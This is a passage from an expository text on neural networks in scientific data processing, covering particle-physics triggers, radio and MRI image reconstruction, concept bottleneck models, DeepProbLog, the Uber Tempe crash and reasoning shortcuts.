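A new event arrives every 25 nanoseconds. The CMS Collaboration reports that AXOL1TL and a related network, CICADA, which works on a map of the energy in the detector, take 50 to 80 nanoseconds per event. The chips therefore have to start on the next event before they finish the previous one.

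In 2024 the two networks selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept. CMS would have kept the rest, more than four fifths of the total, without them. There is some evidence that the scores pick out interesting physics. Physicists calculated the combined mass of pairs of muons in the events that AXOL1TL selected, and found clear peaks at the masses of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. The rarer Z boson stood out more. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, compares the 2025 version of AXOL1TL with a rule based on the total momentum of the jets. In tests on a range of simulated new particles, AXOL1TL found more of them than the rule did while selecting fewer events overall. But physicists can simulate only particles they have imagined, so nobody can measure how well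 the network detects others.

The networks tend to select crowded, energetic events, which other trigger algorithms usually catch already. Their scores also shift when the beams or the detector change, so physicists have to monitor and retrain the networks. In 2025 physicists replaced AXOL1TL's score with the squared difference between an event and its reconstruction. An event's chance of selection may therefore depend on the year it happened.

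Creel's physicists feared losing the reasons for every selection. CMS avoided this by adding the networks to its existing algorithms instead of replacing them. The events that only the networks select make up less than 1 percent of the Level-1 rate, so CMS would lose little if they were all worthless. This is a good justification for a black box that doesn't depend on trusting the scores. ATLAS, another detector at the collider, has been more cautious. According to Giacalone, its first anomaly trigger accepts one event a second at Level 1, with a target of 500.

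### Segmenting images

Holm thought a few disputed pixels were an acceptable tradeoff in segmentation. Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox designed U-Net for this task in 2015, to find cells in microscope images. Segmentation is difficult because a pixel's label depends both on fine detail, such as the exact position of an edge, and on the surroundings, since the same grey could be part of a cell or of the background.

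U-Net handles large-scale context and fine detail separately. *The R2D2 deep neural network series paradigm for fast precision imaging* (Aghabiglou, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. The first half of the network repeatedly filters and shrinks the picture, from 512 by 512 positions to 32 by 32, while the number of values describing each position grows from 64 to 1,024. Each remaining position summarises a large area. The second half enlarges the result step by step, and direct connections from the first half restore the fine detail lost in shrinking. For segmentation, the last layer gives every pixel a score for each possible label.

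People usually measure the result by intersection over union, which is the area where the network's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. In a 2015 competition, U-Net scored 92 percent on one set of cell pictures after training on only 35 partly labelled images. The next best method scored 83 percent.

Like pixel accuracy, this score doesn't show whether a network makes the particles too large or too small. For the same round particles with a radius of 10 pixels, a boundary one pixel too far out scores 100/121, or 83 percent, and a boundary one pixel too far in scores 81/100, or 81 percent.

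U-Net has lasted unusually well. In 2024 Fabian Isensee and colleagues found that many claims to have beaten it on three-dimensional medical scans did not hold up under careful testing. Newer systems are easier to apply to new objects. For example, Meta's SAM 3 (2025) can outline everything in a picture that matches a short phrase, such as "red bicycle".

### Removing noise

Every sensor adds some random error to its readings. If x is the true value of a pixel and n is the noise, the reading is

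y = x + n

To train a denoising network, developers add artificial noise to clean pictures and penalise the difference between the network's output and the clean original. If they use the squared difference, the ideal output is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability, which depends on the training pictures.

Suppose each pixel in a picture of the night sky contains either nothing (0) or a faint star (10), the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and one pixel reads 10. This reading is e², or about 7.4, times as likely with a star as without one. If one training pixel in ten contained a star, the odds of a star are 7.4 to 9, a probability of 45 percent, and the ideal output is 4.5. If half did, the ideal output is 8.8. The cleaned picture therefore depends partly on the training data, even when a sensor has measured every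 pixel.

AIRI, a program that makes pictures from radio telescope data, applies a denoising network thousands of times to a single picture and compares the result with the data each time. Networks can also remove noise by deleting readings. At ALICE, another detector at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists have tested a network that discards clusters of signals that are unlikely to come from the track of a real particle. Giacalone reports that this reduced the number of stored clusters by up to 18 percent without affecting the mass peaks of three known particles. This test is sensible because it measures the effect on later results as well as on the clusters, but it would not reveal the loss of unusual tracks that nobody was looking for.

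### Why many objects fit the same measurements

Some instruments never record a picture at all. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners and radio telescopes measure spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly an object varies in stripes of a particular width and direction. A program then has to calculate the picture. This is an inverse problem, and its usual form is

y = Ax + n

where x is the list of pixel values, A describes how the instrument turns a picture into measurements, n is noise and y is the list of measurements. Scientists know A fairly well from the design of the instrument. They have to work backwards from y to x.

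The smallest example has two pixels. Suppose the instrument measures only their sum, without noise, and gets 10. The pictures (10, 0), (7, 3) and (5, 5) all fit equally well. Better calculation can't determine which is right, because the measurement doesn't contain that information.

The same thing happens in large pictures. If z is a pattern that the instrument can't detect, then Az = 0, and

A(x + z) = Ax + Az = Ax

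Adding z changes the picture but not the measurements. In the example, z is (1, −1) or any nonzero multiple of it. Such patterns always exist if there are fewer measurements than pixels, and they can exist even if there are more. Later simulations in *Towards a robust R2D2 paradigm for radio-interferometric imaging* (Aghabiglou, Chu and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of 262,144 pixels and up to 27 million measurements. The measurements still didn't fully determine the picture, because a radio telescope measures some spatial frequencies many times and others not at all.

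When several answers fit the measurements, the choice between them depends on a prior, an assumption about which answers are likely. In a classical algorithm, someone writes the prior down. For two pixels that sum to 10, a rule favouring few bright pixels gives (10, 0) or (0, 10), and a rule favouring smooth pictures gives (5, 5). A network learns its prior from its training pictures, so if they were all evenly lit, it will give (5, 5).

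The penalty used in training also affects the output. Suppose that 70 percent of the training pictures with a sum of 10 were (10, 0) and the rest were (0, 10). A network trained with a squared penalty would ideally give the average, (7, 3), although no training picture had those values. With a penalty on the absolute difference, it would give the more common picture, (10, 0), which looks more realistic but is completely wrong 30 percent of the time.

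### What checking against the measurements can catch

A program can check a proposed picture x̂ by calculating the measurements it would have produced and subtracting them from the real ones:

r = y − Ax̂

The difference r is the residual. If a network proposes (7, 7) when the measured sum is 10, the residual is −4 and the picture must be wrong. Subtracting 2 from each pixel gives (5, 5), which fits. A network that has to pass this check can't, for example, add a bright star to an empty field if the star would have changed the measurements noticeably.

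But the residual is zero for both (5, 5) and (10, 0). Any error in a reconstruction is the sum of a part that changes the measurements and a part that doesn't. The check can detect only the first part, and only if it is larger than the noise. In 2021 Sayantan Bhadra and colleagues proposed mapping the two parts separately to show where a method had added false features. This works in simulations, where the true picture is available. With a real patient or galaxy, nobody can calculate the undetectable part without measuring more.

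### CLEAN, an explicit algorithm

Radio astronomers have had an explicit algorithm for this problem since 1974, when Jan Högbom published CLEAN. It starts from the *dirty image*, a rough picture calculated directly from the incomplete measurements. In the dirty image, every point of light is smeared into a pattern that astronomers can work out from the positions of the antennas. CLEAN removes these patterns bit by bit:

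1. Find the brightest pixel.
2. Subtract a fraction, often a tenth, of the pattern that a point of that brightness would produce there.
3. Add the same fraction of the brightness to a list of points.
4. Repeat until the remainder looks like noise.
5. Blur the listed points to the resolution of the telescope and add the remainder.

Suppose the pattern is 1 at the point itself and 0.4 on either side. A single star of brightness 10 then appears as 4, 10, 4. The first round subtracts 0.4, 1, 0.4, which leaves 3.6, 9, 3.6, and adds a point of brightness 1 to the list. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the star's brightness is in the remainder.

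Anyone can follow these steps and see that they assume the sky consists of separate points. This assumption works well for stars but badly for clouds of gas, so a later version, multi-scale CLEAN, also subtracts blobs of several sizes.

### R2D2, a series of corrections

R2D2 keeps the outer loop of CLEAN but replaces the search for bright points with neural networks. It starts with an empty picture, x₀ = 0. If d is the dirty image and D is the calculation that turns a picture into the dirty image it would produce, step i is

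rᵢ₋₁ = d − Dxᵢ₋₁

xᵢ = [xᵢ₋₁ + Nᵢ(rᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁)]₊

The first line computes what the current picture leaves unexplained. In the second, the network Nᵢ takes the picture and this remainder and outputs a correction to the picture. The brackets mean that R2D2 replaces negative values with zero, because brightness can't be negative. The first few networks supply broad, smooth shapes, and the later ones add fainter and finer detail.

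Each step has its own network, usually a U-Net, and developers train the networks one after another. They run the first trained network on all the training pictures and calculate what its output leaves unexplained. They then train the second network to correct that output, and so on. Dabbech, Aghabiglou and colleagues (2023) used a version with 15 networks in *CLEANing Cygnus A deep and fast with R2D2*. They trained it on 20,000 synthetic pictures made from medical images and optical telescope photographs, without any radio images.

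In 2025 Aghabiglou and colleagues added a stopping rule. R2D2 now stops when the remainder has almost ceased to change, or when the fit to the data has got worse for a second time. They compared the new version with other methods on 200 simulated observations by the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico. Because they had simulated the observations, they knew the true pictures:

| Method | Where the prior comes from | Accuracy | Average time |
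| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-scale CLEAN | Written rules | 12.0 dB | 107 s |
| uSARA | A written formula | 28.1 dB | 88 s |
| AIRI | A denoising network | 28.3 dB | 114 s |
| A single U-Net | One network, used once | 17.9 dB | 0.6 s |
| R2D2 | A series of networks | 31.2 dB | 5.6 s |

A higher decibel (dB) figure means better accuracy, and every additional 20 dB makes the error ten times smaller. An accuracy of 31.2 dB corresponds to an error of about 3 percent, and 17.9 dB to about 13 percent. The comparison puts CLEAN at a disadvantage because it ran on a slower kind of processor and blurs its images by design.

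The single U-Net shows how much the repeated check matters. It produces a picture in one pass without comparing it with the data, and its remainder, relative to the dirty image, was about 50 times as large as R2D2's.

Radio imaging doesn't strictly require a black box, because it has a known algorithm, uSARA. uSARA looks for a picture that fits the data, has no negative values and can be built from a small number of simple wave-like patterns. It was almost exactly as accurate as AIRI and only 3 dB worse than R2D2, so the main reason to use R2D2 is that it is about 16 times faster. Doboszewski and Elder see such networks as a quicker way to compute something that astronomers could compute by other means, which is a little too generous, since R2D2 and uSARA have different priors and can fill in the unmeasured part of the sky differently.

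R2D2's accuracy also depends on how closely observations resemble its training data. The first version reached 33.7 dB on observations with the settings it was trained for, but 20.2 dB when the researchers varied settings such as pixel size and data weighting. Its typical error grew from about 2 percent to 10 percent. Training the same kind of network on more varied settings raised accuracy in the varied test to 30.0 dB.

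Pictures made from real observations are harder to judge because there is no true picture to compare them with. Dabbech and colleagues tried several versions of R2D2 on Cygnus A, a bright radio galaxy. The pictures were sharper than CLEAN's, and the basic version took 3 seconds, compared with 39 for multi-scale CLEAN. But the remainder was slightly larger than multi-scale CLEAN's, so the extra sharpness did not come from a better fit to the data. One faint, thread-like structure looked sharper in the most elaborate version of R2D2 than in AIRI's picture, but Dabbech and colleagues say they can't tell whether that sharpness is physical.

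Aghabiglou and colleagues later approached this by training the series five times from different random starts and comparing the pictures. Three faint features of Cygnus A appeared consistently in the newest version, while a version with simpler networks missed some of them. Aghabiglou's team takes this as further evidence that the features are real. The consistency makes a random accident of training less likely, but all five series learned from the same pictures and may share the same mistakes.

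### False structures in medical scans

Hospitals want learned reconstruction because MRI is slow. A scanner measures spatial frequencies line by line while the patient lies still. If it skips three out of every four lines, the scan takes roughly a quarter of the time, and a network has to fill in the missing lines.

In 2020 New York University and Facebook ran the second fastMRI challenge to test how well networks could reconstruct brain images from incomplete MRI measurements. They released data from 7,299 brain scans but withheld the complete measurements for 894 of them. Eight groups submitted 19 entries, which were evaluated by radiologists and with automatic measures. The best images were very good, but Matthew Muckley and colleagues, who reported the results, found that some images showed structures that did not exist. In one image, made from a quarter of the measurements, a network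 had added a blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another, made from an eighth, showed a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. A third, from a make of scanner that was not in the training data, showed a false groove or vessel on the surface of the brain.

Older methods also make errors when data are missing, but these often look like blur, streaks or ghost images, which radiologists have learned to recognise. A network trained on brain scans fills gaps with things that look like parts of a brain, so its errors are harder to notice.

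### The dispute about robustness

Also in 2020, Vegard Antun and colleagues tested six reconstruction networks and reported three weaknesses. Tiny changes to the input, chosen to do the most harm, could cause severe errors in the picture. Some networks blurred or lost small details that had not been in their training data, such as letters added to a scan. Some also did worse when they received more measurements than in training, although more data should help. The explicit methods used for comparison were stable.

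The two-pixel example shows where the first weakness comes from. Suppose the instrument measures the sum of the pixels and also a hundredth of their difference. The picture (10, 0) gives the measurements 10 and 0.1, and (5, 5) gives 10 and 0. A network that reconstructs both correctly has to turn a change of 0.1 in one measurement into a change of 5 in each pixel. If the noise is about 0.1, this network will often give the wrong picture. A network that ignores the second measurement is stable, but it can't tell the two pictures apart.

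Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März replied that Antun's results don't hold for learned reconstruction in general. They searched for the most harmful changes to the measurements, both for their own networks and for total variation minimisation, an explicit method with proven stability. Ordinary networks withstood these changes about as well as the explicit method, including on real MRI data. One important step was adding noise to the measurements during training, to keep the networks from relying on differences too small to measure.

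In 2021 Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel found that carefully chosen disturbances harmed both networks and explicit methods. Every method they tested lost a similar amount of accuracy on data unlike the data it had been tuned for, but the networks still produced better pictures on average.

Together, these studies make it hard to argue that networks are inherently less stable than classical methods. Antun's results are still a good reason to test each network, since some did fail. But a stable network can still invent details. A network that always outputs (5, 5) when the sum is 10 is stable, yet it is wrong whenever the true values are (10, 0). Similarly, a false blood vessel can appear in the same place even when the measurements change slightly.

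In 2025 Nina Gottschling, Antun and two colleagues published a mathematical account of the problem. They proved that if a method reconstructs some pictures better than the measurements alone allow, it can wrongly transfer details from one picture to another or become unstable. This applies to any reconstruction method, including explicit ones. The errors arise from patterns that the instrument barely detects or misses entirely. Gottschling and her colleagues also showed that such errors need not be rare, and that standard training may encourage them. Only tests on patients can establish how often a particular scanner will produce a false structure.

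Some of those tests have been encouraging. Patricia Johnson and colleagues (2023) scanned the knees of 170 patients twice, once in the usual way and once in about half the time with a network reconstructing the images. Six radiologists found the two kinds of scan interchangeable for detecting injuries and rated the quality of the faster ones higher. GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips sell MRI scanners that use networks for reconstruction.

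A study of that size provides little information about rare errors. By the rule of three, even if none of 170 scans contained a false structure, the true rate could be up to about 1.8 percent. If a doctor doubts something in a fast scan, scanning the patient again without skipping any lines is better than looking harder at the picture, because the new scan measures the frequencies that the network had to fill in.

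## How do readable systems use a network's output?

Once a network has turned raw readings into quantities with names, an ordinary program can use them. For example, if a network labels every pixel of a micrograph, one line of code can count the pixels labelled "particle" and divide by the total. The general arrangement is

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

where x is the raw input, g is the network, c is a list of named quantities, and f is a rule, an equation or a simple model that gives the final answer y. People can read f, argue about it and change it without retraining g. Whether this makes the whole system readable depends on what the quantities in c really mean, and on whether f is as simple as it could be.

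### Tissue maps of the eye

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses two networks to recommend referrals from optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the back of the eye made with reflected infrared light. The first network, a three-dimensional U-Net, turns the scan into a map with 15 labels for healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. To train it, people outlined the tissues in about 3 of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. The second network receives only the map and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It learned from 14,884 scans of patients whose correct referral was known.

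On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5 percent of cases. Eight specialists judged the same scans, and the best two were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 percent of cases. A single network that predicted the referral directly from the scan had the same error rate as the system, so the intermediate map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

The map made it easier to adapt the system to a different make of scanner. The new scanner's images looked so different that the first network wrongly labelled some structures as extra layers of the retina, and 46.6 percent of the referrals were wrong. The researchers outlined the tissues in 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the first network on the old and new scans together, without changing the second network. The system then made 4 mistakes in 116 cases, or 3.4 percent. With so few cases, the true error rate could be between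 about 1 and 9 percent, so the system may not be more accurate than it was on the original scanner. But the improvement from 46.6 percent is too large to be luck, and it required no new referral decisions for training.

This system is easier to repair than a single network, but it isn't readable, because the second stage is a deep network too. A doctor can compare the tissue map with the scan but can't follow how the second network gets from the map to "urgent". But the system runs five copies of the first network, and their maps differ where the scan is ambiguous, so a doctor can see which labels are doubtful.

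A map also limits what the second stage can use. De Fauw and colleagues point out that one label per pixel may leave out information that doctors need for other diseases.

### Concepts that a person can correct

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made the intermediate quantities match concepts that experts already use. Their network for knee X-rays predicts ten of these concepts, such as the size of bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. A second stage uses only these ten numbers to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Another network predicts 112 features of a bird in a photograph, such as wing colour, and a linear model uses them to choose among 200 species.

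Developers can train the two stages separately or together. Training them together means minimising

(penalty for wrong final answers) + λ × (penalty for wrong concepts)

where λ determines how much the concepts count. On the X-rays, the typical error was 0.42 for the joint version and 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the concepts did no harm. On the birds, the joint version chose the wrong species for 19.9 percent of photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. Training the two stages separately raised this to 24 percent.

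The main advantage is that people can correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the number for that concept, and the second stage recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The researchers simulated these corrections by replacing the network's predictions with stored labels instead of asking radiologists to make them, so they don't know how much a doctor with limited time would improve the results. Radiologists use these concepts when they grade the severity of arthritis, so it isn't surprising that correct concepts lead to better grades. The method may help less where experts disagree about which concepts matter.

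Corrections can also make the answer worse. When Koh and colleagues trained the X-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, its concepts didn't match the labels well, and replacing them with correct values slightly increased the error. In another test, they replaced the second stage, a small neural network, with a linear model. Corrections then helped less, although the accuracy before corrections was similar. This is a problem for anyone who wants a readable second stage, and they could not explain it. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a principled approach to such corrections.

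### A logic program for addition

If people already know the right rule, they can write it down, and the second stage doesn't need to learn anything. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, combined a neural network that recognises digits with a logic program that adds them. The program has one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2

This means that the pictures X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z is the sum of N1 and N2. The network gives each picture a probability for every digit, and the program combines them. For a sum of 8, it calculates

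P(sum = 8) = Σᵢ P(first digit = i) × P(second digit = 8 − i)

Suppose the network gives the first picture a 90 percent chance of being a 3 and a 10 percent chance of being an 8. It gives the second picture an 80 percent chance of being a 5 and a 20 percent chance of being a 6. The probability that the sum is 8 is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent.

The training examples are pairs of pictures labelled with their correct sum, but not with the digit each picture shows. If the correct sum is 8, the logic program calculates how a change in each digit's probability would affect the 72 percent, and the training procedure uses this to adjust the network's weights. The logic program needs the network's outputs for this, but not its weights. Manhaeve and colleagues write that each side treats the other as a black box.

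The rule makes learning easier. According to *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an ordinary network has to learn the answers for 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits. The same network works for numbers with several digits without further training, because a person can extend the rule.

This design has the most readable second stage of the three, because anyone who can read the language can check the whole rule. Its tasks have also been easier than interpreting X-rays or eye scans. *DeepProofLog* (2025), a later system of this kind, still uses adding handwritten numbers as a test.

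### How errors combine

A correct rule gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a rule depends on three recognitions and the network gets each of them right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right in

0.98³ = 0.941

or 94.1 percent of cases. With ten recognitions this falls to 82 percent, and with 35 it is slightly less than half.

Errors often aren't independent, because fog or a dirty lens can spoil every recognition at once. All three recognitions would be right 98 percent of the time if they always failed on the same pictures, and 94 percent of the time if no two ever failed on the same picture. The range widens with more recognitions, and with 35 it runs from 30 to 98 percent.

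The rule also affects whether a network's error changes the result. If a car has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian and both are present, it will still stop when its network misses one of them. A sum is wrong if the network misreads just one digit, although two mistakes can cancel out, as when the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s.

Many programs accept only a label from the network and ignore its score. Suppose a rule applies only if three objects are all present, and the network gives each a score of 0.7. A program that receives only the most likely labels treats all three objects as certainly present and applies the rule. But if the scores are calibrated and the objects are independent, the chance that all three are present is only 0.7³, or about 34 percent. DeepProbLog avoids this mistake because its program calculates with the probabilities.

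### The crash in Tempe

A more serious loss of information between two stages contributed to the death of a woman hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by US transport accident investigators, describes in detail what the car's software did.

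The perception system combined readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Another part of the software then used explicit rules to predict the object's path from its previous positions and a likely goal for its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary.

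Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its previous positions to predict its path. The woman's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
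| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds while she walked towards the car's lane, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

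The car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because the company worried about false alarms. By then the car could not have avoided her within Uber's limits on how hard it was allowed to brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it could have avoided her by braking 2.5 seconds before the impact. It was then more than 45 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits.

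The software contributed to the crash, but the NTSB found that the probable cause was the car's human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its assessment of risks.

After the crash, the readable part of the software let investigators identify the rule that had discarded the woman's previous positions, and Uber could change it. The new version keeps an object's previous positions when its class changes, and it allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her. But it also classified her correctly as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show whether the new rules would have prevented the crash with the old classifications.

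Uber's engineers could have read the old rule before the crash as well. It seems reasonable as long as the classes are correct, since a bicycle and a parked car move differently. The danger becomes clear only when someone asks what the rule does if the classes keep changing. So engineers have to test a readable second stage with the kinds of mistakes the first stage makes.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

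Passing scores instead of labels to the second stage preserves the network's uncertainty, but a score can also contain information beyond the concept it is named after. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with pictures of handwritten digits. One network gave each picture two scores, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5", and a second network used only these scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. Half of the digits were odd, so a second network given only these answers should have been right 50 percent of the time, but the one given the scores was right 69 percent of the time.

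This was possible because a score depends on how much a picture looks like a 4. The first network might score a 9 at 0.02, because it resembles a 4, and a 0 at 0.001. Both scores mean "almost certainly not a 4", but the second network can learn that 0.02 often goes with an odd digit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) similarly explains that the scores preserve some of the structure of the original pictures.

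Leakage makes explanations misleading. Suppose a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease and gives a large weight to a score named "increased tremors". A doctor would conclude that tremors were important for the diagnosis, but the score might be useful because it carries other information from the sensor readings. Leakage can also interfere with corrections. When a doctor replaces a score of 0.02 with 0, she removes any extra information that the second stage was using. This may partly explain why corrections made the X-ray model with a small λ worse.

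Mahinpei and colleagues tested several remedies:

- **Training the concepts first.** If the first network never learns about the final task, it has no incentive to pass on extra information. But the researchers had already trained the odd-or-even system this way, and the scores still leaked.
- **Adding a spare output.** In another experiment, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent properties were present. A model that knows only two of the properties can reach an AUC of 0.875. One that used scores for those two reached 0.999, so the scores must have carried information about the third. The researchers added an unnamed output to hold this information, but the output didn't do so reliably.
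- **Removing correlations between the concepts.** It was still possible to predict each concept from the outputs for the others, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.
- **Rounding the scores to yes or no.** This would stop the leak in the odd-or-even example, where every score rounds to no. But ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of picture, and the researchers found that even a modest number of meaningless concepts of this kind captured a surprising amount about the digits.

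It is useful to compare the system's accuracy using scores with its accuracy using yes-or-no labels. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the leak makes the system much more accurate with scores, the chosen concepts may be irrelevant or incomplete, and experts should revise them.

Not all researchers regard leakage as a fault, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows. In the experiment with three properties, the list of concepts was incomplete, and the predictions would have been much worse without the leak. Accepting leakage is reasonable if people mainly want accurate predictions, but then they shouldn't treat the weights in the second stage as an explanation.

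### Right answers from the wrong concepts

With leakage, a concept's score contains information beyond the concept's intended meaning. A network can also learn entirely wrong meanings for its concepts and still produce the right final answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study this problem, which they call a *reasoning shortcut*, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

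Their example is a self-driving car with a rule that it must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Its developers train the network using only the correct decisions, stop or go, in the same way that DeepProbLog learns from sums. The network learns to label pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so no test of its decisions can reveal the mistake. Someone then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency:

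| Scene | Network's label | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road, green light | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Red light only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, and may hit the pedestrian |
| Red light and pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, and may hit the pedestrian |

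The ambulance's new rule is sensible and would work if the labels were right. Someone could read both rules carefully and find nothing wrong with either.

The network can mislabel the scenes in 26 ways without changing the car's decisions. The table's four scenes cover every combination of the two concepts. The network has to label the first scene "neither", because any other label would make the car stop. It can label each of the other three scenes "red light", "pedestrian" or "both", because all three labels make the car stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labellings that produce the right decisions, and only one of them labels every scene correctly.

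Marconato and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let c be the true concepts in a scene and α(c) the labels that the network gives them. Under certain simplifying assumptions, the training can't distinguish the right labels from any others that satisfy

f(α(c)) = f(c)

for every combination c in the training data. Collecting more pictures of the same four scenes therefore doesn't help. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. The car's rule treats red lights and pedestrians in the same way, so swapping them never changes a decision. In the paper's own example, a network has to satisfy several additions, and it can exchange the digits 1 and 2 without breaking any of them.

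### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train the network on several tasks with different rules. If the developers also train it on the ambulance's decisions, it has to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. Only four of the 27 ways of labelling the scenes then remain. They differ only in whether the network also finds a red light when there is a pedestrian, which doesn't affect either vehicle's decisions.

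Marconato and colleagues tested this with a few pairs of digits. They measured digit recognition by F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false recognitions and has a maximum of 100. A DeepProbLog model scored 0 when trained only on sums and 99.8 when trained on sums and products together. This makes sense because the sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers, apart from their order. A second task that separates the concepts this well is hard to find, especially outside arithmetic.

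Another remedy is to use the same network to read each picture separately. If it reads every 3 as some digit d, then d + d has to be 6 when two 3s are added, so d must be 3. The same argument works for every other digit. In an experiment with all possible pairs of digits, 29 of 30 DeepProbLog models learned a reasoning shortcut when one network processed both pictures together. None did when the network read them separately, as in the original DeepProbLog.

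This protection depends on which pairs are in the training data. If a 2 only appears next to a 6, the network can read them as a 3 and a 5 and still get 8. When trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, DeepProbLog scored 85.1 for the sums and 0.1 for the digits, even though it read the pictures separately. Labelling some of the digits didn't improve the digit score by itself. Adding two training penalties to those labels raised it to 96.2, but the same combination reached only 47.2 with another method.

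The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the final answers. Marconato and colleagues tried this with pictures of real traffic, using 21 concepts and four actions, such as stopping or turning left. They also tried an entropy penalty, which discourages the network from using only a few of the concepts:

| Training of DeepProbLog | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
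| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All of these | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The concept labels improved the concepts by about 21 points but made the actions slightly worse. A developer who looked only at the actions would choose the entropy penalty alone and get worse concepts. The labels also helped little with left turns, because many labels for the relevant concepts were wrong. The researchers concluded that nobody had a general method for avoiding reasoning shortcuts.

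Those results are from 2023, and researchers have developed other methods since. Some try to make the network assign low confidence to concepts that the rules don't determine, which would at least warn people that a label might be wrong. The 2025 survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* covers ways to diagnose and reduce reasoning shortcuts, but also includes an impossibility result about bounding their risk. In 2026, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* still described them as a critical problem. The newer methods may work better than the ones in the table, but developers can't assume that these methods solve the problem for a particular set of rules.

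Developers can test the concepts directly even if labelling all the training data would be too expensive. They should choose test pictures that separate concepts the rule treats alike. In the car example, a few pictures of pedestrians at green lights would show that the network labels pedestrians as red lights, an error that even a thousand pictures of empty roads and red lights would miss.

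## What goes wrong when processed data are reused?

In the ambulance example, the network's labels were good enough for the car but dangerous for the ambulance. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2020 that people should judge a scientific model by its *adequacy for purpose*, meaning whether it is good enough for a particular use, rather than by how closely it resembles the world overall. This depends partly on who uses the model, with what method and in what circumstances. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) applies the same standard to data.

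For example, the denoising network described earlier turned a reading of 10 into 4.5, although the pixel contained either a star with a brightness of 10 or nothing. If the training pictures were typical, such errors largely cancel out over many pixels, so an astronomer can use the processed file to measure the total light from a large patch of sky. The same file can't be used to list the stars, because nothing in that sky has a brightness of 4.5. An astronomer who receives the file can't tell from it which of these uses is safe.

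Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that this standard can fail when the people who use data did not produce them. The producers may not know what the data will be used for, and the users may not know how the data were made. This is normal when people reuse a network's output.

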